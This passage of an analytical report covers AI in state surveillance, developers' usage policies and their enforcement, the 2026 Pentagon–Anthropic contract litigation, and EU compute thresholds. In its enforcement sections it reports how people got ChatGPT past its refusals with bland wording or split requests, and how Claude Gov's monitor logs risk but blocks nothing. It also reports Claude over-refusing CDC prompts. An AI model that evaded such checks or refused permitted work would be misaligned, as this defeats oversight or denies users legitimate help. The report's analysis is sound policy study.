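The surveillance act and the executive order mostly concern how agencies collect and handle information. According to the ACLU and CDT, surveillance of nearly 300,000 foreign targets under Section 702 collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including Americans' messages to those targets. Analysts can search this material for information about Americans without a warrant. Surveillance under the executive order involves no court and can also capture Americans' messages when they pass through other countries.

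Agencies have sometimes interpreted their limits loosely. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of virtually every American phone call under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. It argued that a few of them might prove useful later. The ACLU and CDT expect agencies to make similar arguments about AI, since an agency can claim that a model might find a hidden pattern in almost any dataset.

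Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Maven does not meet this definition if it recommends a building and an officer approves the strike, even if the officer decides in seconds. The directive sets no minimum time for review. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the very short time available for review makes meaningful human control increasingly difficult.

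The 2024 framework, which the Biden administration issued with a national security memorandum that October, came closer to regulating analysis itself. It prohibited AI uses such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. It also required agencies to guard against excessive trust in AI when a system could seriously affect people. This requirement addresses the kind of mistake Bloomberg's sources described. But an agency's chief AI officer could waive the required safeguards, for instance if they would unacceptably impede critical operations.

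The framework's standing has been uncertain since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum and put Biden's national security memoranda under review. Trump's orders did not themselves cancel the framework. A year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military "AI-first", with AI supporting work from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The Pentagon has kept its principles for responsible AI, but according to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for verifying AI output across the military and intelligence agencies.

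Courts can correct an agency's reading of the law only if a case reaches them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved a warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public did not see their reasoning for years. People who sue over surveillance usually struggle to prove that they were watched, and if they can, the government may invoke state secrets to have the case dismissed. Someone profiled by an agency using bought data would have the same difficulty, and would probably never learn of the profile.

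## Usage policies: what they forbid and how they are enforced

People who never learn that an agency has profiled them get little help from the courts. The developer of a hosted model can still refuse to take part, and its usage policy sets out when it will refuse. The policy is a private set of rules triggered by use, listing purposes that customers agree to avoid in return for access. Some of these purposes are tied to particular deployers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, are a contract that includes the usage policy, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the contract. The people a customer spies on are not parties to that contract and would normally have no right to enforce it.

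Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, has three tiers of rules. The rules apply to anyone who uses the company's products, whichever model they choose.

The top tier, called the Universal Usage Standards, forbids some uses outright. The middle tier covers advice and decisions in eleven areas, such as credit, hiring and medical treatment. There, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the customer must tell the person affected that AI was involved. The last tier adds duties for certain products. For example, a company that offers a public chatbot must tell users they are talking to an AI.

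The choice of tier matters a great deal for governments. An immigration agency may use Claude to recommend whether to grant asylum, as long as a qualified official reviews the recommendation and the applicant knows AI was used, but police may not use Claude even to suggest whom to investigate. Either decision can lead to a person losing their freedom, and the policy does not explain why human review is enough only in the asylum case.

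### Surveillance and police work

The main surveillance clause forbids customers from targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, movements, online activities, communications or associations. It also covers analysis of data collected earlier, so an agency can't avoid the rule by buying location records from a broker. Another clause forbids building or improving surveillance tools, which matters in cases like the Malian platform, where Claude wrote software but was never given the dossiers.

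Customers also may not unmask anonymous users or compile dossiers in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. They may not use Claude to pick out content for a government to censor, or to score people's trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives further examples of prohibited uses, such as building profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics.

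The exclusions allow customers to track people who have agreed to it, such as bank clients who consent to tracking for fraud detection, and to analyse aggregated or anonymous data. They also allow journalism and content moderation, unless these serve a forbidden purpose.

The earlier example of the 10,000 social media posts shows how much the policy leaves to interpretation. The policy clearly forbids the secret police from making their list. A market researcher who only counts opinions by city is doing aggregated analysis, which is allowed. But the table in the example shows each author's politics without that author's consent. Anthropic would have to decide whether making such a table counts as "tracking" the authors.

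Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned all official law enforcement use, with listed exceptions for back-office work and analyzing data to find missing persons. The company replaced this list in 2025, and its *Usage policy update* (2025) said the new wording was clearer and did not change what was allowed.

The current text instead allows police work unless a specific ban applies. Police may not use Claude to monitor people during an investigation, or to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest or charge someone. They may use it for legal research, and apparently to translate a witness statement, since no ban covers that.

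The current text also leaves it unclear whether police may search phone data for a missing person. Such a search tracks someone without consent, and the exception that allowed it is gone. Anthropic probably doesn't mean to forbid these searches, but a careful police force would have to check with the company.

### Political targeting and deceptive campaigns

Anthropic has greatly loosened its rules on political use. In 2024, it barred customers from using Claude to promote any candidate, party or political position, or to lobby officials. It lifted that blanket ban in 2025 because users said it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. It kept its bans on deception and voter targeting, and described the activity it still prohibited as "misleading or invasive".

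The November 2026 version also removed the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as Rijo (2026) found by comparing the two versions in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the change as refocusing the elections section, and as part of refining the political restrictions in each version to allow appropriate uses of its models.

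Press accounts differed on whether the policy had become stricter or looser. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that the company was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, while Rijo told campaigns that a blanket ban had ended. Both accounts have some basis, because the company made its rules on deception more detailed but removed its ban on targeting. The new text took effect nine days after the 3 November election, so the old targeting ban applied throughout the campaign.

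The case for dropping the ban is fairly good if the worry is persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring an argument to the individual added less than one point to its effect. The case is weaker on privacy, because a campaign that infers a voter's religion or finances from scattered data intrudes on that voter even if its message changes nobody's mind. The surveillance clause might still cover some of this, since it forbids "targeting" people by monitoring their online activities, but its examples suggest that Anthropic wrote it with police and spies in mind.

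The new section on deceptive campaigns gathers rules that had been scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic says the old policy already prohibited the underlying conduct. The section applies to political and commercial deception alike, and forbids customers to

- run fake people, media outlets or organisations to mislead others about who is speaking or how many people agree
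- hide who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials
- plant misleading sources where search engines and AI systems will find them
- build or sell tools for such campaigns.

The sponsorship rule fits the documented influence operations well. It would cover the UN testimony that a UAE operator wrote for others to deliver, whether or not any of it was false. It also covers companies that sell fake grassroots support.

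Anthropic no longer lists automated news and media content as a high-risk use. The previous version of its policy required publishers who generated articles automatically with Claude to have a human review them and to label them as AI-generated, so honest publishers now have fewer duties. Fake news networks never followed the labelling rule, but Anthropic can no longer object to them simply because a label is missing.

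### How the other developers' rules differ

Anthropic's rivals draw the lines in different places. Companies revise these texts often, so the table gives the version for each.

| Developer and version | Surveillance | Political campaigning | Military and intelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bans tracking people without consent and building tools for it | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | Bans weapons work and battlefield management, unless a government contract says otherwise |
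| OpenAI, October 2025 | Bans monitoring or profiling people without authorisation | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans weapons work; national security and intelligence uses need approval |
| Google, December 2024 | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | No general ban; bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | No specific clause |
| Meta, for Llama 3.3, December 2024 | Bans handling sensitive personal data without the legal right to do so | No general ban; bans disinformation | Bans military use and espionage, with exceptions for some governments |
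| xAI, January 2025 | Bans violating people's privacy | No general ban | No general ban; bans weapons of mass destruction |

All five companies have some rule that could apply to surveillance. xAI's and Meta's rules rely heavily on existing privacy law, so they are weak against a state whose own law permits the surveillance. Anthropic's and Google's rules depend on consent, which a secret police force cannot plausibly claim to have.

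OpenAI is now the strictest of the five on campaigning. Its critics include Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who finds such rules arbitrary. He points out that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a post promoting it, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). His objection has some force, but OpenAI's rule is at least easy to state, whereas Anthropic must judge whether each campaign is deceptive.

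Most changes to the rules on military use since 2024 have loosened them. In January 2024, OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on weapons. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors, and later to allied governments. In February 2025, Google dropped the promise in its published AI principles not to build weapons or surveillance technology that violates international norms.

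A few changes tightened the rules instead. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* announced bans on inferring race or religion from biometric data, on emotion recognition for purposes such as interrogation, and on government censorship. All three bans remain in the current policy, which exempts emotion recognition for medical or safety purposes.

### Exceptions for chosen governments

A developer can also relax its rules for one customer without changing the public text. Since June 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if the company judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. The wording of this provision is the same in the 2024 and 2026 versions.

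In the notation used earlier, each such contract removes some pairs (*d*, *p*) from the forbidden list *L*, but the purpose stays forbidden for everyone else. When Anthropic introduced the exception, it gave the example of foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies and said its bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and weapons would remain. Its later dispute with the Pentagon was about how far a contract should go beyond that.

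OpenAI gets a similar result by forbidding national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". Meta's exception covers a class of governments rather than individual customers.

There are sensible reasons for exceptions. An intelligence agency cannot ask a suspected arms smuggler for consent, and a policy written for the general public would rule out most of the agency's work. A contract can also impose training, record-keeping or limits on targets that a public policy could not. But outsiders usually can't read these contracts, so they can't learn from the public policy whether a ministry may use Claude on their messages.

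### From an automated flag to a ban

Enforcement starts with classifiers, which can flag or block requests. In 2023, OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of campaign or lobbying text. It had just objected to a product from FiscalNote, a Washington firm, that helped interest groups send bulk messages to elected officials, but not to another FiscalNote product that used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their emails. Software can measure volume more easily than intent, but a busy, honest campaign also produces a lot of text.

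Automatic bans are risky because violations are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations on the Claude.ai app were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations broke the election rules. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 20 violations. False alarms could easily outnumber them, as in the earlier example of an agency looking for 100 dangerous people. About half of a classifier's flags would be wrong even if it caught every violation and wrongly flagged only one innocent conversation in 50,000.

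A developer therefore needs to look at more than one message, and Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use for this purpose. The old policy let the company throttle, suspend or terminate access if it "learned" of a violation. The November policy lets it do so if it suspects one, and adds warnings and partial limits as options. The change helps against operators who split a project into harmless-looking pieces, since proof may never appear in any single request. It also exposes innocent customers to penalties on weaker evidence. Anthropic says that being blocked by an automatic safeguard does not by itself mean that a user broke the rules.

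Identity checks supply some of the missing context. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked some business customers for government identification before giving them access to certain models. These checks mostly control access to dangerous capabilities. A consultant who wants an ordinary model to write database software has little reason to apply for special access, so they may never face an identity check.

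The last steps are to ban the account and warn others. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on selected cases, which other companies can search for matching behaviour. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This sharing can help a rival recognise an operator, but it doesn't oblige the rival to ban anyone, and a rival with looser rules may not object to the behaviour.

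### How well the rules hold

The 0.002% figure is reassuring about ordinary users but is much weaker evidence about organised misuse. If it refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. Anthropic also took the sample before the final weeks of the campaign. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American Claude.ai conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the earlier share. The company says misuse remained rare.

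A rate also counts all violations equally. One conversation might produce a single misleading post, while another sets up software for a thousand fake accounts. The count includes only violations that the analysis recognised, so a skilled operator who hid their purpose would make the measured rate too low.

Outside testers have got ChatGPT to produce campaign material despite OpenAI's rules. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that in 2023 the Washington Post asked for a message urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and got one immediately. In a later experiment, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary subscription to produce personalised campaign advertisements in perhaps five minutes.

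By 2026 enforcement had improved but was still erratic. When the Post's reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers in late July and early August, it wrote them, but it refused the same request about a month later. It also wrote an email soliciting donations for a named candidate, then declined an identical request the same day.

According to the Post, 39 congressional candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, and two of them said in official filings that they had used the subscriptions for advertising, which the rules forbid. A subscription alone doesn't show a violation, since campaigns may use ChatGPT for internal work, but OpenAI could have checked the two candidates who reported using it for advertising.

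These tests measure only the chatbot's refusals, which are one stage of enforcement. OpenAI might have reviewed a real campaign's account later. Even so, when a model applies a rule inconsistently within one day, honest customers can't easily tell what is allowed, and people intent on breaking the rule have a reason to try again after a refusal.

### Who controls the rules and who can see the use

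The company that writes a usage policy also interprets, enforces and can change it. Anthropic has had five versions of its policy since September 2023, and gave customers five weeks' notice of the latest. Anthropic says it updates the policy as it learns how people use its models. Frequent revision lets a company respond to misuse much faster than a legislature can. But the company can drop a protection just as quickly, and voters who benefited from the targeting ban had no formal say in ending it.

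Private deployments make enforcement harder. Anthropic's policy covers customers who use Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller, but Anthropic may not see what they do. Amazon says it does not share prompts on its Bedrock cloud service with the models' developers. Amazon can run its own checks for abuse, but it may lack the case history that lets Anthropic's investigators recognise an operator. On a classified government network, the developer may have to trust the customer to report its own violations.

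Unauthorised resale also hides the user. The policy forbids customers from providing Claude through proxies or letting banned people use their accounts, but DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. Banning a forwarding account cuts off everyone who uses it without identifying them.

Banned users can also open new accounts under other names or switch suppliers. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group that supported him. The group planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

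Some licences for open-weight models also contain usage rules, but the developer can hardly enforce them, because it must find the violator without any logs and then sue. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta replied that its licence prohibited this, but could do little more. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict what the model is used for, so a police force that used R1 to profile dissidents would not breach the licence.

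An operator who only needs to sort posts loses little by switching to such a model. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model named in the "Peer Review" code, has been free to download since July 2024.

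## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

A government that wants to use one of the leading closed models has to agree on terms with its developer. In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic failed to agree on two limits on use. The dispute led to two federal court rulings within a month, one in favor of each side. The court records also revealed contract terms and emails that usually stay private.

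### What the contract allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Judge Rita Lin describes the terms of use in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 they allowed the military to use the models for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

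For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem. While they were in force, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Unlike the commercial version of Claude, Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. Lin therefore calls the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

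If an analyst had used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only from an official, a contractor or a journalist. By contrast, Anthropic could at least find and close the account of the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the same two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

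The effect of the clause is easy to state in the notation used earlier. For a government customer *d*, it makes

(*d*, *p*) ∈ *L* only if the law forbids *d* to pursue purpose *p*.

The developer's own bans no longer apply, and the remaining limits depend on how the law is interpreted. In practice, the agency's lawyers interpret it first, and they may be the only ones who do so for secret programmes.

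Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. He described this as a demand for "an approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, a military official could understandably object to having to call a supplier during a mission.

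Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier to protect its systems from sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

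Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Claude within 180 days.

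The talks continued after Michael signed a memorandum on 2 March calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for each side

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict the military, but neither voters nor Congress chose Amodei. On this view, a company that adds its own limits to a military contract is making public policy without a mandate.

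There is also a practical argument against the limits. The phrase "mass surveillance" has no obvious boundary, so the military and its supplier may disagree about whether a mission crosses it, and commanders would not want to discover this during a war. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side, stresses this uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a supplier of critical technology taking the business and keeping control over lawful military uses.

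Anthropic conceded much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. The company gave separate reasons for its two bans.

Anthropic's argument on autonomous weapons was about reliability. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how "these particular models" behave and fail. If a weapons system chose 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the pace at the start of the war on Iran, and was right 99% of the time, it would attack ten wrong targets with nobody checking them first.

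This reverses the usual logic of a capability threshold, because Anthropic wanted to restrict Claude for something it could not do well enough. If *q* is the model's measured reliability at a task and *q*\* is the level the task demands, the ban applies while

*q* < *q*\*

and a better model could end it. A developer has a real advantage in judging *q*, since it trained the model and has seen many of its failures. It is less clear that a developer should also choose *q*\*, because that depends on how much risk to civilians and soldiers a country will accept in war.

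Anthropic based the surveillance ban partly on reliability too, because it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company's main argument was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and this argument gets stronger as models become more capable. The military's purchases of location data are an example of the gap in the law.

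The government can reply that Congress should fix an outdated law. That is a good answer to who should decide, but it leaves Americans without the protection until Congress acts. In the meantime, a supplier's refusal can protect them, but only from uses of its own product.

Nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Most of the litigation was therefore about the penalties. Neither ruling requires Anthropic to accept the clause or the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits.

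### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two different supply chain laws. On 9 March Anthropic challenged each of them in the court that could hear it.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law about attacks on military systems through suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
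| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | The same acts, or extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Steps before exclusion | Consult officials, make written findings and notify Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, with a delay allowed in urgent cases, and make written findings |
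| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

Under either law, the official must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Lin also reviewed more government actions than the judges in Washington, who considered only the exclusion under section 4713. Her case included Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the designation under section 3252. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including free speech and due process, and found that the designation violated the statute.

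The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" probably explains part of the split. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger under the earlier law as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company that argues openly about a contract does not fit that description well. The 2018 wording has no such limit, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert".

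In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority with Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling and argues that Congress's own words point to different threats. The criticism is reasonable because the statute's definition begins with sabotage, but its phrase "any person" is hard to read as "any foreign enemy".

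### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, quotes Katsas, who accepted that Anthropic had shown the first two elements but found no causal link.

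Katsas concluded from the timeline that the dispute was about a contract term, despite the "pungent" language of Hegseth's post. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons and surveillance in January 2026, and acted only after he rejected the clause.

Lin gave more weight to what officials wrote at the time. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth condemned the company's "arrogance". Lin also pointed to conduct that made no sense if officials really feared sabotage, such as Michael's email of 4 March and the government's later work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. According to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon,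 began deploying Mythos around April.

Katsas's timeline convincingly explains why Anthropic lost its military contract. It explains less well why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a firm that sold boots to the army could not use Claude for payroll. Those wider penalties look much more like punishment, and only Lin considered them. So the rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, although Lin also rejected the narrower designation that most resembles the one Katsas upheld.

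The courts also split on procedure. Lin found that the government had shown no urgency that justified acting before it heard from Anthropic. Katsas was satisfied that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it received the determination on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which casts doubt on whether the threat was urgent. But replacing software during a war takes time, so the plan doesn't prove that officials were insincere.

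### What Anthropic could control

Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. That claim failed in the San Francisco case. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model does not change after delivery and that the company cannot access it. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In Lin's account, the government's remaining concern was that officials did not trust Anthropic.

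In April the appeals court asked a slightly different question. It told both sides to address whether Anthropic can affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The word "before" matters because it covers training, when Anthropic teaches Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks. Katsas relied on the fact that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

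In one known case, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin notes that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She found no sign that the agency thought anyone had added the limits maliciously.

In the other disputed episode, an Anthropic executive made a comment to a Pentagon software supplier that officials took as questioning Claude's use in a military operation. Katsas wrote that the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to Lin, the record did not show what the executive was worried about or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

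The two courts' technical findings are compatible. A developer can shape what a model refuses until it hands the model over, and after that it has no control. The two kinds of restriction therefore work very differently:

- A contract ban can cover a precise purpose, such as monitoring Americans in bulk, but it stops nobody who is willing to break it in secret.
- A trained refusal works without the developer's help, but it has the weakness seen in the Iranian cases, where bland wording got past it. It may also stop a legitimate disease researcher.

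The Pentagon can test for trained refusals and should find the frequent ones, but it may miss one that appears once in 100,000 requests. Judge Katsas raised this sort of worry at the hearing in May, saying "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of every large language model, so unpredictability alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors.

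The claim that Claude is too unpredictable for the Pentagon to rely on under human supervision also supports Anthropic's argument about weapons, because a model that unpredictable is not ready to choose targets without supervision.

Anthropic could not enforce the bans, so the simplest explanation for why the Pentagon fought them so hard is that officials objected on principle to a supplier setting the terms. A contract can also influence people who intend to obey it. A contractor's lawyer may block a project that breaches the terms, and an employee who sees a breach can report a specific violation. These effects are probably modest, and they are weakest in a secret programme whose managers have already decided that the work is lawful.

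### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Published summaries of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent contradict each other. Reason reports that she found the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, and so did not reach the First Amendment question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case file, says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the case file is probably missing a "not". Henderson had also criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

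On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates new uncertainty for everyone who sells to the government.

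The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to take this one.

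In the San Francisco case, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary March order to the Ninth Circuit, which docketed the appeal on 2 April. Her August judgment is final at the trial level, and the government would have to appeal it separately to get it overturned.

For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's judgment rejects the broader measures, which protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to defence contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Neither ruling restores the two limits to any Pentagon contract.

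### What rival companies accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". His January order applied to any AI contract, so Google, xAI and OpenAI would also have to accept the clause to sign a new one on the Pentagon's standard terms. Lin's account of the talks gives no specific terms for Google or xAI. If either company signed the clause without additions, only law and Pentagon policy limit its military customers.

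OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the agreement barred domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that law and Pentagon policy already reflected these principles. In a memo to staff that the press later obtained, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his assessment needs checking.

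OpenAI's limit on weapons added little to existing law. The published wording barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's ban would also have applied where those rules allow a weapon to act alone. A clause like OpenAI's could still have some value if it held the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

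OpenAI strengthened the surveillance limit by revising it. The first published version mostly cited existing statutes and orders. In early March OpenAI announced additional wording against the deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. Intelligence agencies maintain that they may buy such data without a warrant, so this wording forbids something the government considers lawful. However, because it bans only deliberate monitoring, it does not cover Americans whose messages are collected during surveillance of foreigners.

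The revision also weakens the Pentagon's stated principle, Hegseth's demand for access for every lawful purpose, by ruling out the monitoring of Americans with lawfully bought data. Officials may have found this exception easier to accept from a company that had first agreed to the general clause.

OpenAI's safety layer could matter more than the contract's wording if it lets the company see or block requests. Anthropic's contract had stricter bans, but the company could do neither on Claude Gov. A weaker promise may protect people better than a stronger one if the developer can check only the weaker one. But if OpenAI's software can stop a lawful mission, the Pentagon has given OpenAI more practical control over operations than Anthropic had. If it can't, the public depends on the Pentagon to report its own breaches, as it did under Anthropic's contract.

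## Compute-triggered and use-triggered law in the EU and the United States

Unlike a contract or usage policy, legislation can bind a developer and its customers regardless of what they have agreed. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models depend mainly on training compute. Its rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a police database with a language model inside it, depend mainly on use. In the United States, the two kinds of rule are in separate laws, often from different governments.

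### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The Act places its strictest model duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has the "high impact capabilities" that the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

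According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. In the same notification, it can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". A developer whose training run went badly might argue, for example, that the model performs far below others of its size. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the class.

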